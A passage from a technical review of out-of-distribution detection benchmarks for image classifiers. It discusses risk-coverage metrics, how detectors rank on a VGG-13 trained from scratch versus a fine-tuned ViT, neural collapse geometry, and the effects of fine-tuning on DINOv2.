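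Seeing the test classes during pretraining doesn't always make a test easier. Miyai and colleagues found that the effect depends on how the backbone was pretrained. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining on ImageNet-21k especially helped with NINCO classes that also occur in ImageNet-21k, and saw no substantial difference. Overlap is harder to avoid on SSB-hard, because all its classes come from ImageNet-21k. Many fine-tuned backbones were pretrained on that dataset, so they may have trained on labelled images of classes that count as novel in the test. A fair report would list the test classes that occur in the pretraining data and give their results separately.

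All these benchmarks consist of everyday photographs. OpenMIBOOD (Gutbrod et al., 2025) instead tests 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 medical datasets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise its results as showing that methods that work on natural images often fail on medical ones, and that feature-based detectors beat probability-based ones in most settings. ViM, which is strong on ImageNet, gave inconsistent results. A ranking from ImageNet is therefore weak evidence about which detector to use in a hospital.

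### Novel inputs and the classifier's own errors

A classifier can also be wrong about a familiar input, for example by labelling a cat as a dog. Whether a detector should flag that cat depends on the task:

| Input and label | Detecting novel inputs | Detecting errors on ID inputs | Detecting any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog labelled "dog" | accept | accept | accept |
| Cat labelled "dog" | accept | flag | flag |
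| Fox labelled "dog" | flag | not in the test | flag |

Detecting misclassified inputs and detecting novel inputs favour different scores. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is low when the top two classes have similar probabilities, which is where many errors occur. A distance-based score can be high for a typical-looking cat that the classifier gets wrong. Even a detector that perfectly separates novel from familiar inputs will accept every such cat, because the cats are familiar inputs.

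Risk-coverage metrics measure how well a score detects failures of either kind. Rank $n$ test inputs from the highest score to the lowest, and let $\ell_i$ be 1 if the label of the $i$-th input is wrong and 0 if it is right. A novel input always counts as wrong. Accepting the top $m$ inputs gives a coverage of $m/n$, and the *selective risk* is the share of those $m$ with wrong labels. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages this risk over all levels of coverage:

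$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell_i$$

AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, divides the accepted errors by all $n$ inputs instead of the $m$ accepted ones:

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell_i$$

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use AURC and AUGRC as their main metrics, and lower is better for both. They credit AURC to Geifman and colleagues (2018) and AUGRC to Traub and colleagues (2024), who proposed it to correct faults in AURC.

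To see the difference, suppose a detector ranks four inputs in the order right, wrong, right, wrong. The selective risks are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, so AURC is 0.33, while AUGRC is 0.25. If the first two inputs swap places, AURC rises to 0.58 and AUGRC to only 0.31. AURC rises more because the error is now the only input accepted at the lowest coverage, which makes the selective risk there 1. AUGRC rises less because it counts accepted errors as a fraction of all four inputs.

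Both metrics mix the quality of the detector with the accuracy of the classifier. If a share $e$ of all test inputs has wrong labels, and $A$ is the AUROC for separating right labels from wrong ones, then for a large test set

$$\text{AUGRC} \approx e(1-e)(1-A) + \frac{e^2}{2}$$

Suppose fine-tuning cuts $e$ from 20% to 10% and leaves $A$ at 90%. AUGRC falls from 0.036 to 0.014, although the score ranks failures no better than before. The user benefits from fewer wrong answers, but we can't tell from the drop in AUGRC whether fine-tuning helped the detector. To determine that, a comparison of frozen and fine-tuned backbones also needs the AUROC for ID against OOD inputs and the classifier's accuracy.

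## Rankings on a network trained from scratch and on a fine-tuned transformer

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked 22 detectors on VGG-13, a small convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet-1k and then fine-tuned. Scores based on class prototypes ranked much higher on VGG-13 than on the ViT, so the benchmark may show an effect of fine-tuning.

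The benchmark's "CTM" is the version that uses classifier weights, called the "weight cosine" here to distinguish it from CTM proper. The latest revision tests neither CTM proper nor plain k-nearest neighbours. It uses class means mainly in the Mahalanobis scores, and stored neighbours only in NNGuide.

### Networks and test sets

Each network was trained on one of four small-image datasets. SuperCIFAR-100 is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones, and iSUN and LSUN are collections of scene images.

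| Training set | Classes | Near OOD | Mid OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | iSUN, two LSUN sets, house numbers | Places365, textures |
| SuperCIFAR-100 | 20 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | same as above | same as above |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | same as above | same as above |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, iSUN, two LSUN sets | Places365, textures | house numbers |

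A clustering algorithm sorts the OOD sets into three groups using four distances between CLIP embeddings. Two of the distances compare whole collections of images, one compares each OOD image with the nearest class mean, and one compares it with the class names. For Tiny ImageNet, the "far" group contains only house numbers, so any result for that group comes from a single OOD set.

The VGG-13 networks come from three training schemes:

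- *ConfidNet* trains an ordinary classifier, then adds a module that predicts the probability of the correct class.
- The *DeVries* scheme lets the network take hints about the correct label during training, at a cost, and learns a confidence from how much help it needs.
- *Deep Gamblers* adds an "abstain" option to the list of classes.

The ViT results form a single group, with 40 networks against 280 for VGG-13.

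For each detector, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier picked the network version on which it did best on ID validation images. The versions differed in settings such as whether training used dropout (randomly switching off units). With ConfidNet on CIFAR-10, they used VGG-13 networks trained with dropout for energy and networks trained without it for the weight cosine. The VGG-13 rankings therefore partly reflect differences between networks. On the ViT, all detectors had the same dropout setting within each dataset.

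The OOD tests exclude ID images that the classifier mislabels. Otherwise a detector would get credit for flagging those mistakes, which the benchmark tests separately.

### Three more detectors

Three of the competitors need a definition. fDBD, short for fast decision boundary detector, measures how far a feature lies from the boundaries between the predicted class $c$ and the other classes. With $C$ classes and an overall training mean $\mu$, the score is

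$$S_{\text{fDBD}}(x)=\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_k(x)}{\|w_c-w_k\|\,\|z-\mu\|}$$

The logit gap divided by $\|w_c-w_k\|$ is the distance to the decision boundary between classes $c$ and $k$. Dividing this distance by $\|z-\mu\|$ keeps features from scoring high merely because they are far from the training mean.

GradNorm asks how strongly the classification layer's weights would change if training pushed the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. The size of that gradient works out as

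$$S_{\text{GradNorm}}(x)=\Big(\sum_j |z_j|\Big)\sum_k\Big|p_k(x)-\frac{1}{C}\Big|$$

so a high score takes a large feature, a confident prediction, or both.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which training features vary most. PCA reconstruction error measures how much of a new feature vector those directions don't capture. The kernel version first normalises the features and describes each by its similarity to a few thousand stored training examples, so it can fit curved clusters that a flat subspace fits poorly.

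### From scores to groups of winners

AUGRC values differ so much between datasets that an average would mostly reflect the hardest ones. The benchmark therefore works with ranks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier illustrate the procedure with six methods that try to detect ordinary classification errors on CIFAR-10, using three training schemes with five runs each:

1. Rank the six methods by AUGRC within each of the 15 runs, with 1 for the best.
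2. Average each method's ranks over the 15 runs.
3. Apply a Friedman test, which checks whether the averages are further apart than chance would make them.
4. If they are, compare every pair of methods with Conover's test.
5. Form groups in which no method differs significantly from any other, and report the best group.

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| GEN (an entropy of the softmax probabilities) | 1.67 |
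| Learned confidence | 2.20 |
| MSP | 3.07 |
| Weight cosine | 3.93 |
| fDBD | 4.60 |
| Energy | 5.53 |

If the methods were equally good, every average would be close to 3.5. For $m$ methods, $N$ runs and average ranks $\bar R_j$, the Friedman statistic is

$$Q=\frac{12N}{m(m+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\bar R_j-\frac{m+1}{2}\Big)^2$$

Here $Q$ is 46.16, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred million times.

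In the pairwise step, two methods count as different if their average ranks are more than about 0.87 apart. GEN and the learned confidence differ by 0.53, so they form the top group. MSP is just close enough to the learned confidence to tie with it, but differs from GEN by 1.40, so it stays out. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix gives a cut-off of 1.34, which would also tie fDBD with energy. Conover's standard formula gives 0.87 and reproduces the published groups.)

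The 22 detectors form 231 pairs. If all the detectors were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 12 false differences on average. The main results are not corrected for this. As a check, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. Every reported top group was contained in a corrected one, but the average size grew from 2.8 detectors to 5.0. A detector's place in a reported top group is therefore fairly reliable, but its absence from one may mean little. In near-OOD tests on VGG-13, for example, the weight cosine is in 6 of the 12 top groups without the correction and in 10 with it.

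Even the corrected tests probably overstate the certainty. They count AURC and AUGRC results from the same run as separate evidence, although both come from the same scores.

### Which detectors led

These detectors appeared most often in the top groups:

| Test | VGG-13, from scratch | ViT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | GEN, MSP, learned confidence | GEN, MSP |
| Near OOD | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | No clear leader |
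| Mid OOD | Weight cosine, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA |
| Far OOD | Weight cosine, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

The residual score is the feature-based part of ViM, without the logits. pNML estimates how easily refitting the last layer with the test input under each possible label would change the prediction.

Softmax-based scores found ordinary errors best on both networks. For OOD inputs, which scores did best on VGG-13 also depended on the training set. The weight cosine did best on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, energy alone led in the mid tests, so a stronger shift doesn't by itself put prototype scores ahead. On CIFAR-100, the weight cosine, NNGuide and fDBD shared the lead in the mid tests, but only fDBD was still among the leaders in the far tests.

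On the ViT, kernel PCA was in the top group for three of the four datasets in the mid tests. The paper does not list the weight cosine among the leading detectors on the ViT at any level of shift. In the first version of the benchmark, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier posted in November 2025, GradNorm also stayed competitive on the ViT. In the latest revision, it is in only one top group on the ViT, for far OOD with Tiny ImageNet, where the far inputs are house numbers. It enters more top groups if the features are filtered first. Yet GradNorm was the single best detector in 13% of the individual ViT tests, nearly three times its share if all 21 detectors won equally often. It seems to do very well on some tests and badly on others, and the bad results worsen its average rank.

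Some of these patterns depend on the choice of metric and grouping. Under AUGRC, feature-based detectors make up 49% of the top groups for near OOD and 81% for far OOD across both networks. Under FPR95, their share rises only from 52% to 61%. The ViT's winners are also less clear under OpenOOD's two-way split of near and far. For CIFAR-100, eight detectors share the top far group under this split, including NNGuide, fDBD and the Mahalanobis distance.

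### How large the differences are

AUGRC shows how far ahead the best detector is, which ranks don't, and here it is easy to convert to AUROC. Because the OOD tests leave out misclassified ID images, the only wrong labels belong to OOD inputs. By the earlier approximation, a difference in AUGRC then equals the difference in AUROC multiplied by $e(1-e)$, where $e$ is the share of OOD inputs. That factor is at most 1/4, so a difference of 0.001 in AUGRC corresponds to at least 0.4 percentage points of AUROC.

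Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report a full set of scores for one test, which uses a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 and iSUN scenes as the OOD set. The last column assumes that half the inputs are OOD.

| Detector | Rank of 22 | AUGRC × 1,000 | AUROC points behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight cosine | 1 | 175.89 | 0 |
| NNGuide | 2 | 175.92 | 0.01 |
| fDBD | 3 | 177.83 | 0.8 |
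| Energy | 7 | 179.06 | 1.3 |
| Kernel PCA | 8 | 179.07 | 1.3 |
| MSP | 14 | 180.18 | 1.7 |
| Residual | 21 | 213.94 | 15.2 |
| GradNorm | 22 | 226.11 | 20.1 |

The first fourteen detectors are within two points of one another, so avoiding the last two matters far more than picking the first. Someone choosing among the fourteen could reasonably go by speed or memory.

The weight cosine fell further behind the best detector on the ViT, so its decline there isn't only a reordering of detectors with similar scores. The benchmark measures this gap in each test as the detector's AUGRC minus that of the best detector. On the ResNet-18 networks, the weight cosine's gap averaged 3.6 thousandths in mid tests and 2.6 in far tests. For the ViT, the paper reports only the best result among eight common detectors, including the weight cosine. That result had a gap of 8.9 thousandths in mid tests and 10.6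 in far tests. The weight cosine's gap must have been at least as large, equivalent to at least 3.5 and 4.2 points of AUROC.

But the same minimum applies to the other seven detectors, including energy, the maximum logit and MSP, so the usual logit-based scores also did poorly on the ViT. Of the eight, fDBD did best in far tests and NCI did best in mid tests. NCI is a close relative of the weight cosine, adding a measure of feature size to the alignment between a centred feature and the predicted class's weight vector, and it beat all three logit-based scores in the mid tests. The benchmark gives good evidence that residual and reconstruction scores overtook prototype scores on this ViT, but much weaker evidence that logit-based scores did.

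### Whether fine-tuning caused the change

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest a mechanism. If the pretraining data include dogs, foxes, wolves and coyotes but the fine-tuning data include only dogs, fine-tuning may stretch the "dog" region of feature space to cover all four, since nothing in the new data separates them. A fox would then have well-developed features that lie inside the dog region, so comparing it with a dog prototype would do little to show that it is out-of-distribution.

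This is plausible, and it fits their finding that the ViT's features cluster less tightly around the class means. But they measured those features only after fine-tuning, and they cite earlier work in which the features of transformers trained from scratch on small images clustered less tightly than those of convolutional networks. Architecture alone could therefore explain at least part of the difference.

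Pretraining also complicates the comparison. Tiny ImageNet's classes come from ImageNet, so the ViT had probably been trained on labelled photographs of many of them before they were used as near-OOD inputs for the CIFAR datasets, while VGG-13 had not been trained on any. Separating these causes would require a ViT trained from scratch, a pretrained VGG-13, and the same pretrained ViT with its backbone frozen, none of which the benchmark includes.

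*One Model, Many Behaviors* tests 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training. No detector was best for every training recipe. Training alone can evidently change how detectors rank, which makes it more plausible that fine-tuning affected the ranking on the ViT, but doesn't show that it did.

The latest revision includes some frozen backbones with new classifiers on top. Unlike the ViT, these backbones learned from unlabelled images. For each dataset, the table shows which single detector did best on average. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier picked these detectors after seeing the results, from the same 21 candidates in every column.

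| Training set | Mid, fine-tuned ViT | Mid, frozen | Far, fine-tuned ViT | Far, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Kernel PCA | Weight cosine | Residual | Mahalanobis |
| CIFAR-100 | Kernel PCA | NCI | ViM | Mahalanobis++ |
| SuperCIFAR-100 | Kernel PCA | NCI | Residual | Mahalanobis++ |
| Tiny ImageNet | ViM | ViM | GradNorm | NCI |

Scores that use class means or class weights win seven of the eight comparisons on frozen backbones and none on the fine-tuned ViT. This is the benchmark's most suggestive evidence that fine-tuning weakens such scores, but it is weak because the frozen backbones also had different pretraining. The contrast is also smaller than the scores' names suggest, because the Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to directions in which training features hardly vary, and the residual score measures much the same directions. In near-OOD tests there is almost no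 contrast, with ViM winning on three of the four datasets for both kinds of backbone.

The rankings may also not carry over to larger datasets. Mahalanobis++ beat the plain Mahalanobis distance in 61% of the ViT tests but rarely reached a top group on these small-image datasets. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran the detectors on 47 pretrained ImageNet models, Mahalanobis++ was the best detector in 34% of the tests, more than any other.

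## How training shapes the clusters these scores rely on

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain their rankings by how each network's features cluster. They argue that training VGG-13 from scratch pulled each class's features into a compact group that matched the classifier's weights, which suited the weight cosine. The fine-tuned ViT's features formed looser groups that matched its classifier's weights poorly. Their argument relies on a pattern called neural collapse, and in the February 2026 revision of their benchmark they measure how close each network came to it.

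### Four properties of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 convolutional networks on seven image datasets. They continued for 300 or 350 passes through the data, long after the networks labelled nearly every training image correctly. During this last phase, the features just before the classification layer settled into a simple arrangement with four properties:

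- *Variability collapse* means that the features of each class gather at their class mean.
- *Equal spacing* means that the class means, measured from the overall mean of all features, have the same length and are as far apart in angle as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two of them is $-1/(C-1)$.
- *Self-duality* means that each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its class mean, again measured from the overall mean.
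- *Nearest-mean classification* means that the network always picks the class whose mean is closest to the input's feature.

With three classes, the arrangement lies in a plane. Early in training, the features of cats, dogs and horses form three wide, overlapping clouds. Each cloud then shrinks towards a point, and the three points move to the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the overall mean. Lines from the centre to the corners are 120 degrees apart, which matches the cosine of −1/2 that the formula gives. The weight vectors also turn to point at the corners.

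Papyan and colleagues proved that variability collapse and equal spacing lead to self-duality and nearest-mean classification if the classification layer is optimal for the features. If a network's weights and means don't line up, at least one of these three conditions doesn't hold.

### Measuring variability and self-duality

For $N$ training images with an overall mean feature $\mu$, the spread within classes and the spread between class means are

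$$\Sigma_W=\frac1N\sum_i (z_i-\mu_{y_i})(z_i-\mu_{y_i})^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B=\frac1C\sum_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top$$

and the variability is their ratio,

$$V=\frac1C\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger\big)$$

The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ in the directions where the class means differ and is zero in all others. Spread within a class along those other directions therefore doesn't affect $V$. Ten class means differ in at most nine directions, so $V$ can be tiny even if each class's features vary widely in hundreds of others.

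If the class means are equally spaced at a distance $r$ from the overall mean, the formula simplifies to

$$V=\frac{C-1}{C}\cdot\frac{s^2}{r^2}$$

where $s$ is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of a feature from its class mean within the directions that count. In a triangle whose corners are one unit from the centre, clouds with $s$ = 0.3 give a variability of 0.06, and clouds with $s$ = 0.1 give 0.0067.

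For self-duality, put the weight vectors side by side in a matrix $W$ and the centred class means $\mu_k-\mu$ in a matrix $M$. The error is

$$E=\left\|\frac{W}{\|W\|}-\frac{M}{\|M\|}\right\|^2=2-2A, \qquad A=\frac{\sum_k\langle w_k,\mu_k-\mu\rangle}{\|W\|\,\|M\|}$$

where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The alignment $A$ is roughly the average cosine between a class's weight vector and its centred mean. Perfect alignment gives an error of 0, and weights at right angles to the means give an error of 2.

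### Why collapse should help, and the missing premise

The case for prototype scores has four steps:

1. Training pulls the feature of a familiar image towards its class mean.
2. The cosine between the two therefore approaches 1.
3. The feature of a novel image falls in a gap between the class means, so its largest cosine stays well below 1.
4. A threshold slightly below 1 separates the familiar images from the novel ones.

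In the triangle, a novel feature halfway between two corners is 60 degrees from each and scores only 0.5.

For the weight cosine, the argument also needs self-duality, and even perfect self-duality isn't quite enough. Self-duality concerns class means after the overall mean is subtracted, but neither CTM nor the weight cosine subtracts it. In the earlier example of furry dogs and cats, the weights line up exactly with the centred means, yet a typical dog has a cosine of only 0.32 with the dog weights. The shared fur entry also narrows the gap for CTM, since an input halfway between the two means has a cosine of 0.95 with each.

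Step 2 describes training images, but a detector has to score new ones. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured variability on training and test images for several convolutional networks and five datasets. It often fell close to zero on training images but never did on test images. When they increased the training set of a ResNet-18 from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, variability rose on the training images and fell on the test images. Low variability on training images therefore doesn't guarantee tight clusters on new images.

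In step 3, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier assume that novel features lie between the prototypes or at right angles to all of them. This assumption does not follow from the four properties, which do not describe novel inputs.

A construction that Hui and colleagues use for another purpose shows how badly the premise can fail. It starts with a classifier that labels every training image correctly, and adds layers that replace its feature with a list with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class. The training features now collapse perfectly, and their means are equally spaced. But a fox that the classifier labels "dog" gets exactly the same feature as every dog, so its cosine with the dog prototype is 1, and no score computed from these features can flag it.

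### The figures for VGG-13 and the fine-tuned ViT

These are the benchmark's measurements, with the alignment computed from the self-duality error as $A = 1 - E/2$:

| Training set | Network | Variability | Self-duality error | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-13 | 0.0081 | 0.0320 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 0.0120 | 1.2692 | 0.37 |
| SuperCIFAR-100 | VGG-13 | 0.0095 | 0.0519 | 0.97 |
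| SuperCIFAR-100 | ViT | 0.0152 | 1.0922 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-13 | 0.0079 | 0.1279 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 0.0124 | 0.8535 | 0.57 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-13 | 0.0021 | 0.0322 | 0.98 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ViT | 0.0372 | 1.1292 | 0.44 |

(The benchmark's text defines the within-class spread around the overall mean instead of the class means. With ten classes, that formula would normally give at least 0.9, so the published figures must use the class means.)

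The ViT is further from collapse than VGG-13 on all four datasets, mostly because each class's weights are less aligned with its centred mean. On Tiny ImageNet, the typical angle between them is about 10 degrees for VGG-13 and 64 degrees for the ViT.

On the three CIFAR datasets, the ViT's variability is only about 1.5 times VGG-13's. On Tiny ImageNet it is almost 18 times VGG-13's, but still small in absolute terms. If the class means were equally spaced, the ViT's variability of 0.0372 there would mean that a feature typically lies 19% as far from its class mean as the class mean lies from the overall mean, compared with about 5% for VGG-13. This conversion is only rough for the ViT, because its class means are less evenly spaced. On CIFAR-10, the cosines between them have a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.07 for VGG-13.

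By this measure, the ViT's features still form fairly tight clusters, at least in the directions that separate the class means. The term "weak collapse" better describes how well its classifier matches those clusters than how tight they are.

### Does the geometry explain the rankings?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the weight cosine's difficulties on CIFAR-100 to a lack of variability collapse, but this fits the VGG-13 results poorly, because VGG-13's variability is slightly lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Its self-duality error is about four times as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet. But the errors on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are practically equal, and energy led the mid-OOD tests on one while the weight cosine did best on the other. Something else, perhaps the number of classes, must matter too.

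The difference in misalignment between the two networks gives a straightforward reason for the weight cosine to do worse on the ViT. If we ignore the overall mean, a familiar Tiny ImageNet image exactly at its class mean has a weight cosine of about 0.98 on VGG-13 and 0.44 on the ViT. The threshold can be lowered to match, but on the ViT a novel input still has far more room to score higher than a typical familiar image, by pointing more directly along some class's weights.

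The maximum logit and energy scores use the same weights, so misalignment could hurt them too. That would fit the benchmark results, where the usual logit-based scores also did poorly on the ViT.

None of this applies to CTM with class means, because an image whose features match its class mean scores exactly 1 regardless of the weights' direction. If fine-tuning makes CTM worse, the cause has to be a wider spread of familiar features, a smaller angle between the class means, or novel features closer to those means. Given the benchmark's variability figures, a wider spread is a plausible explanation on Tiny ImageNet but a weak one on the CIFAR datasets.

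There is some evidence that the position of novel features matters more than the tightness of the familiar clusters. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier projected VGG-13's features onto the main directions of variation in the training data, which improved CTM and NNGuide on mid OOD. The projection didn't make the familiar clusters tighter. Their variability went from 0.0081 to 0.0082 on CIFAR-10 and rose from 0.0079 to 0.0259 on CIFAR-100. They conclude that the improvement came from how the projection moved the novel features relative to the prototypes. Measurements on familiar images alone could not have predicted the improvement.

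### Directions that survive from pretraining

For the ViT, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose that fine-tuning leaves much of the pretrained feature space in place. Fine-tuning on ten classes does not require the network to remove every direction that once separated 1,000, so novel inputs may still vary along those directions.

They split a feature into a part the new classifier uses and a part left over from pretraining, $z = z_{\text{task}} + z_{\text{rest}}$. The leftover part is at right angles to all the weight vectors, so it has no effect on the logits. It does make the feature longer, which lowers the weight cosine:

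$$\cos(w_k,z)=\frac{\langle w_k,z_{\text{task}}\rangle}{\|w_k\|\sqrt{\|z_{\text{task}}\|^2+\|z_{\text{rest}}\|^2}}$$

The alignment figures are consistent with this proposal. An alignment of 0.44 means that the component of a centred class mean perpendicular to the class's weights is about twice as long as the component along them. The classes would then differ in many ways that the new classifier doesn't use. But the misalignment could also come from short training, since fine-tuning usually takes far fewer passes through the data than the hundreds Papyan and colleagues used.

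Leftover directions can help detection if familiar images vary little in them. Suppose a dog and a fox both have a task part of length 3 that points exactly along the dog weights, while their leftover parts have lengths 1 and 4. Their logits are identical, but the dog's cosine is 0.95 and the fox's is 0.60, so the leftover part distinguishes them. If the leftover parts of ordinary dogs ranged in length from 0 to 5, however, the fox's would not stand out. This may be why the residual score and ViM did well on the ViT, since they measure novelty in directions where training features vary little.

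The benchmark doesn't report matching figures for the ViT before fine-tuning. Variability needs only labelled features, so it can be computed on the frozen backbone, and linear probing would supply the weights needed to compute the alignment. The benchmark's geometry tables also leave out the novel features.

### What stronger collapse can erase

Collapse can also go too far. Hui and colleagues imagine a network trained to sort the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into "animals" and "objects". If its features collapse completely, even on test images, every image maps to one of two points. A classifier using these features can assign only one class to each point, so it can't identify the ten original classes with more than 20% accuracy. Similarly, if the network mapped an unfamiliar animal to the "animals" point, a detector using these features couldn't distinguish it from the familiar ones.

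Hui and colleagues tested a milder version with eight of the classes. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of animals from four kinds of objects, saved it at several stages, and fine-tuned each saved network to tell all eight classes apart. The more the training features had collapsed, the lower the accuracy after fine-tuning. This is evidence that collapse removes detail or at least makes it harder to recover, although they didn't test OOD detection.

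### Experiments that control collapse

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, changed the amount of collapse deliberately and did measure detection. They trained networks from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes, with three parts:

1. An *encoder* produces the features. An extra term in its loss pushes each feature away from its nearest neighbour in the batch, which discourages collapse.
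2. A *projector* of two layers transforms these features. Its weights are fixed in an equally spaced pattern, and its output has length 1, both of which encourage collapse.
3. A classification layer uses the projector's output.

They tested the energy score on eight OOD sets and trained new classifiers on the OOD classes to see how much useful detail the encoder and projector each kept. On VGG17, the projector's variability was 0.39 and the encoder's 2.18. Energy accepted 65.1% of OOD images with the projector and 87.6% with the encoder. The encoder was better for recognising the new classes, with an error of 41.9% compared with 66.4% for the projector. ResNet-18 and a small ViT showed the same trade-off. Losing detail about new classes therefore doesn't have to hurt detection, which only requires noticing that an input is new.

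The encoder and projector differ in depth as well as in degree of collapse, so comparing separately trained networks is more informative. The table shows variability and average FPR95 before and after each change.

| Network and change | Variability | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG17, ordinary → full method | 0.766 → 0.393 | 94.9 → 65.1 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary → full method | 1.110 → 0.341 | 97.4 → 69.7 |
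| ViT-Tiny, ordinary → full method | 2.467 → 2.748 | 90.2 → 83.2 |
| VGG17, trainable → fixed projector | 0.498 → 0.393 | 74.0 → 65.1 |
| VGG17, no normalisation → normalisation | 0.579 → 0.393 | 68.9 → 65.1 |
| VGG17, one → two projector layers | 0.375 → 0.393 | 87.4 → 65.1 |

In four of the six comparisons, stronger collapse came with better detection. But on ViT-Tiny, detection improved by seven points even though variability rose and self-duality got worse. Adding a second projector layer on VGG17 improved detection by 22 points, although the features were slightly less collapsed. Fixing the projector and normalising its output also made self-duality worse, so better alignment cannot explain those gains.

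Harun and colleagues conclude that stronger collapse improves detection, but their results for the encoder don't fully support this. Removing the term that discourages collapse in the encoder raised the FPR95 from 65.1% to 67.5%. Switching to batch normalisation, which made the encoder more collapsed, raised it to 69.5%. Detection worked best on this network when the encoder's features were varied and tight clusters formed only at the end of the network.

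These experiments are limited evidence about prototype scores on fine-tuned networks, because they all use the energy score and none of the networks was pretrained on other data. The ordinary VGG17 and ResNet-18 also did about as badly as a random score, which would accept 95% of OOD images, and the ordinary ViT-Tiny was only about five points better, so there was unusually large room for improvement. Some test images may show known classes, since one of the eight sets, ImageNet-R, consists of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. The variability figures are also far higher than the benchmark's. If both papers computed them in the same way, the gain from reducing variability from 0.77 to 0.39 is little help in predicting the effect of a difference between 0.037 and 0.002.

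If the last layer discards useful detail, a detector can also use features from earlier layers. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (*Prototype Fusion*, 2026) compute class means at several depths, take the input's largest cosine similarity to them at each depth, and average the results. They argue that this captures differences visible before the features fully collapse. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, their detector reached an average AUROC of 95.0%, compared with 91.7% for NNGuide. The main comparisons don't include CTM, which uses the same kind of score on last-layer features alone, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the earlier layers.

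## Tests before and after fine-tuning

Several papers compare the same detector on one pretrained model in different states, such as frozen and fully fine-tuned, so differences in architecture or pretraining can't explain changes in detection performance. Fine-tuning improved detection in some tests and worsened it in others. In one study of text, it lowered the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector from 100% to 92% on one task and raised it from 82% to 93% on another.

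Nearly all of these tests use k-nearest neighbours or the Mahalanobis distance. None includes CTM, so the evidence on plain class means is indirect.

### Losing accuracy and losing a lead

Fine-tuning can hurt a distance-based score in two ways. The score's own AUROC can fall, which is an *absolute* loss, or its lead over a logit-based score can shrink, which is a *relative* loss. Write $D$ for the AUROC of the distance-based score and $L$ for that of the logit-based one:

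$$\text{absolute change} = D_{\text{tuned}} - D_{\text{frozen}}$$

$$\text{relative change} = (D_{\text{tuned}} - L_{\text{tuned}}) - (D_{\text{frozen}} - L_{\text{frozen}})$$

Fine-tuning can worsen a detector's results without reducing its lead over a baseline, or the reverse. Suppose the neighbour score's result falls from 90% to 85% after fine-tuning, and MSP's falls from 88% to 80%. The neighbour score does five points worse, but its lead over MSP grows from two points to five. The absolute change matters to anyone deciding whether to fine-tune. Someone who already has a fine-tuned network only needs to know which score works best on it.

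A frozen backbone has no logits for the new task, so $L_{\text{frozen}}$ has to come from linear probing.

### DINOv2 on ImageNet

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct recent test on images in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They first ran the neighbour score on the frozen backbone of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a large collection of images. They then fully fine-tuned the model on ImageNet-1k for 40 epochs (passes through the data) and ran the score again. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC.

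| OOD set | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 3.0 / 98.3 | 5.7 / 97.7 |
| SUN | 36.0 / 91.5 | 36.4 / 90.2 |
| Places | 42.8 / 88.9 | 43.3 / 88.2 |
| Textures | 35.3 / 91.1 | 28.0 / 92.7 |
| Average | 29.3 / 92.4 | 28.3 / 92.2 |

(The paper prints 92.67% as the average AUROC of the frozen model, but its four values average 92.43%.)

Detection got worse on three of the four sets, but the averages barely changed, so Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that simple fine-tuning degrades detection is too strong. The iNaturalist result deserves the most weight, because many images in Places and Textures show known ImageNet classes. FPR95 on iNaturalist nearly doubled, though from a very low level. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.7% to 86.0%.

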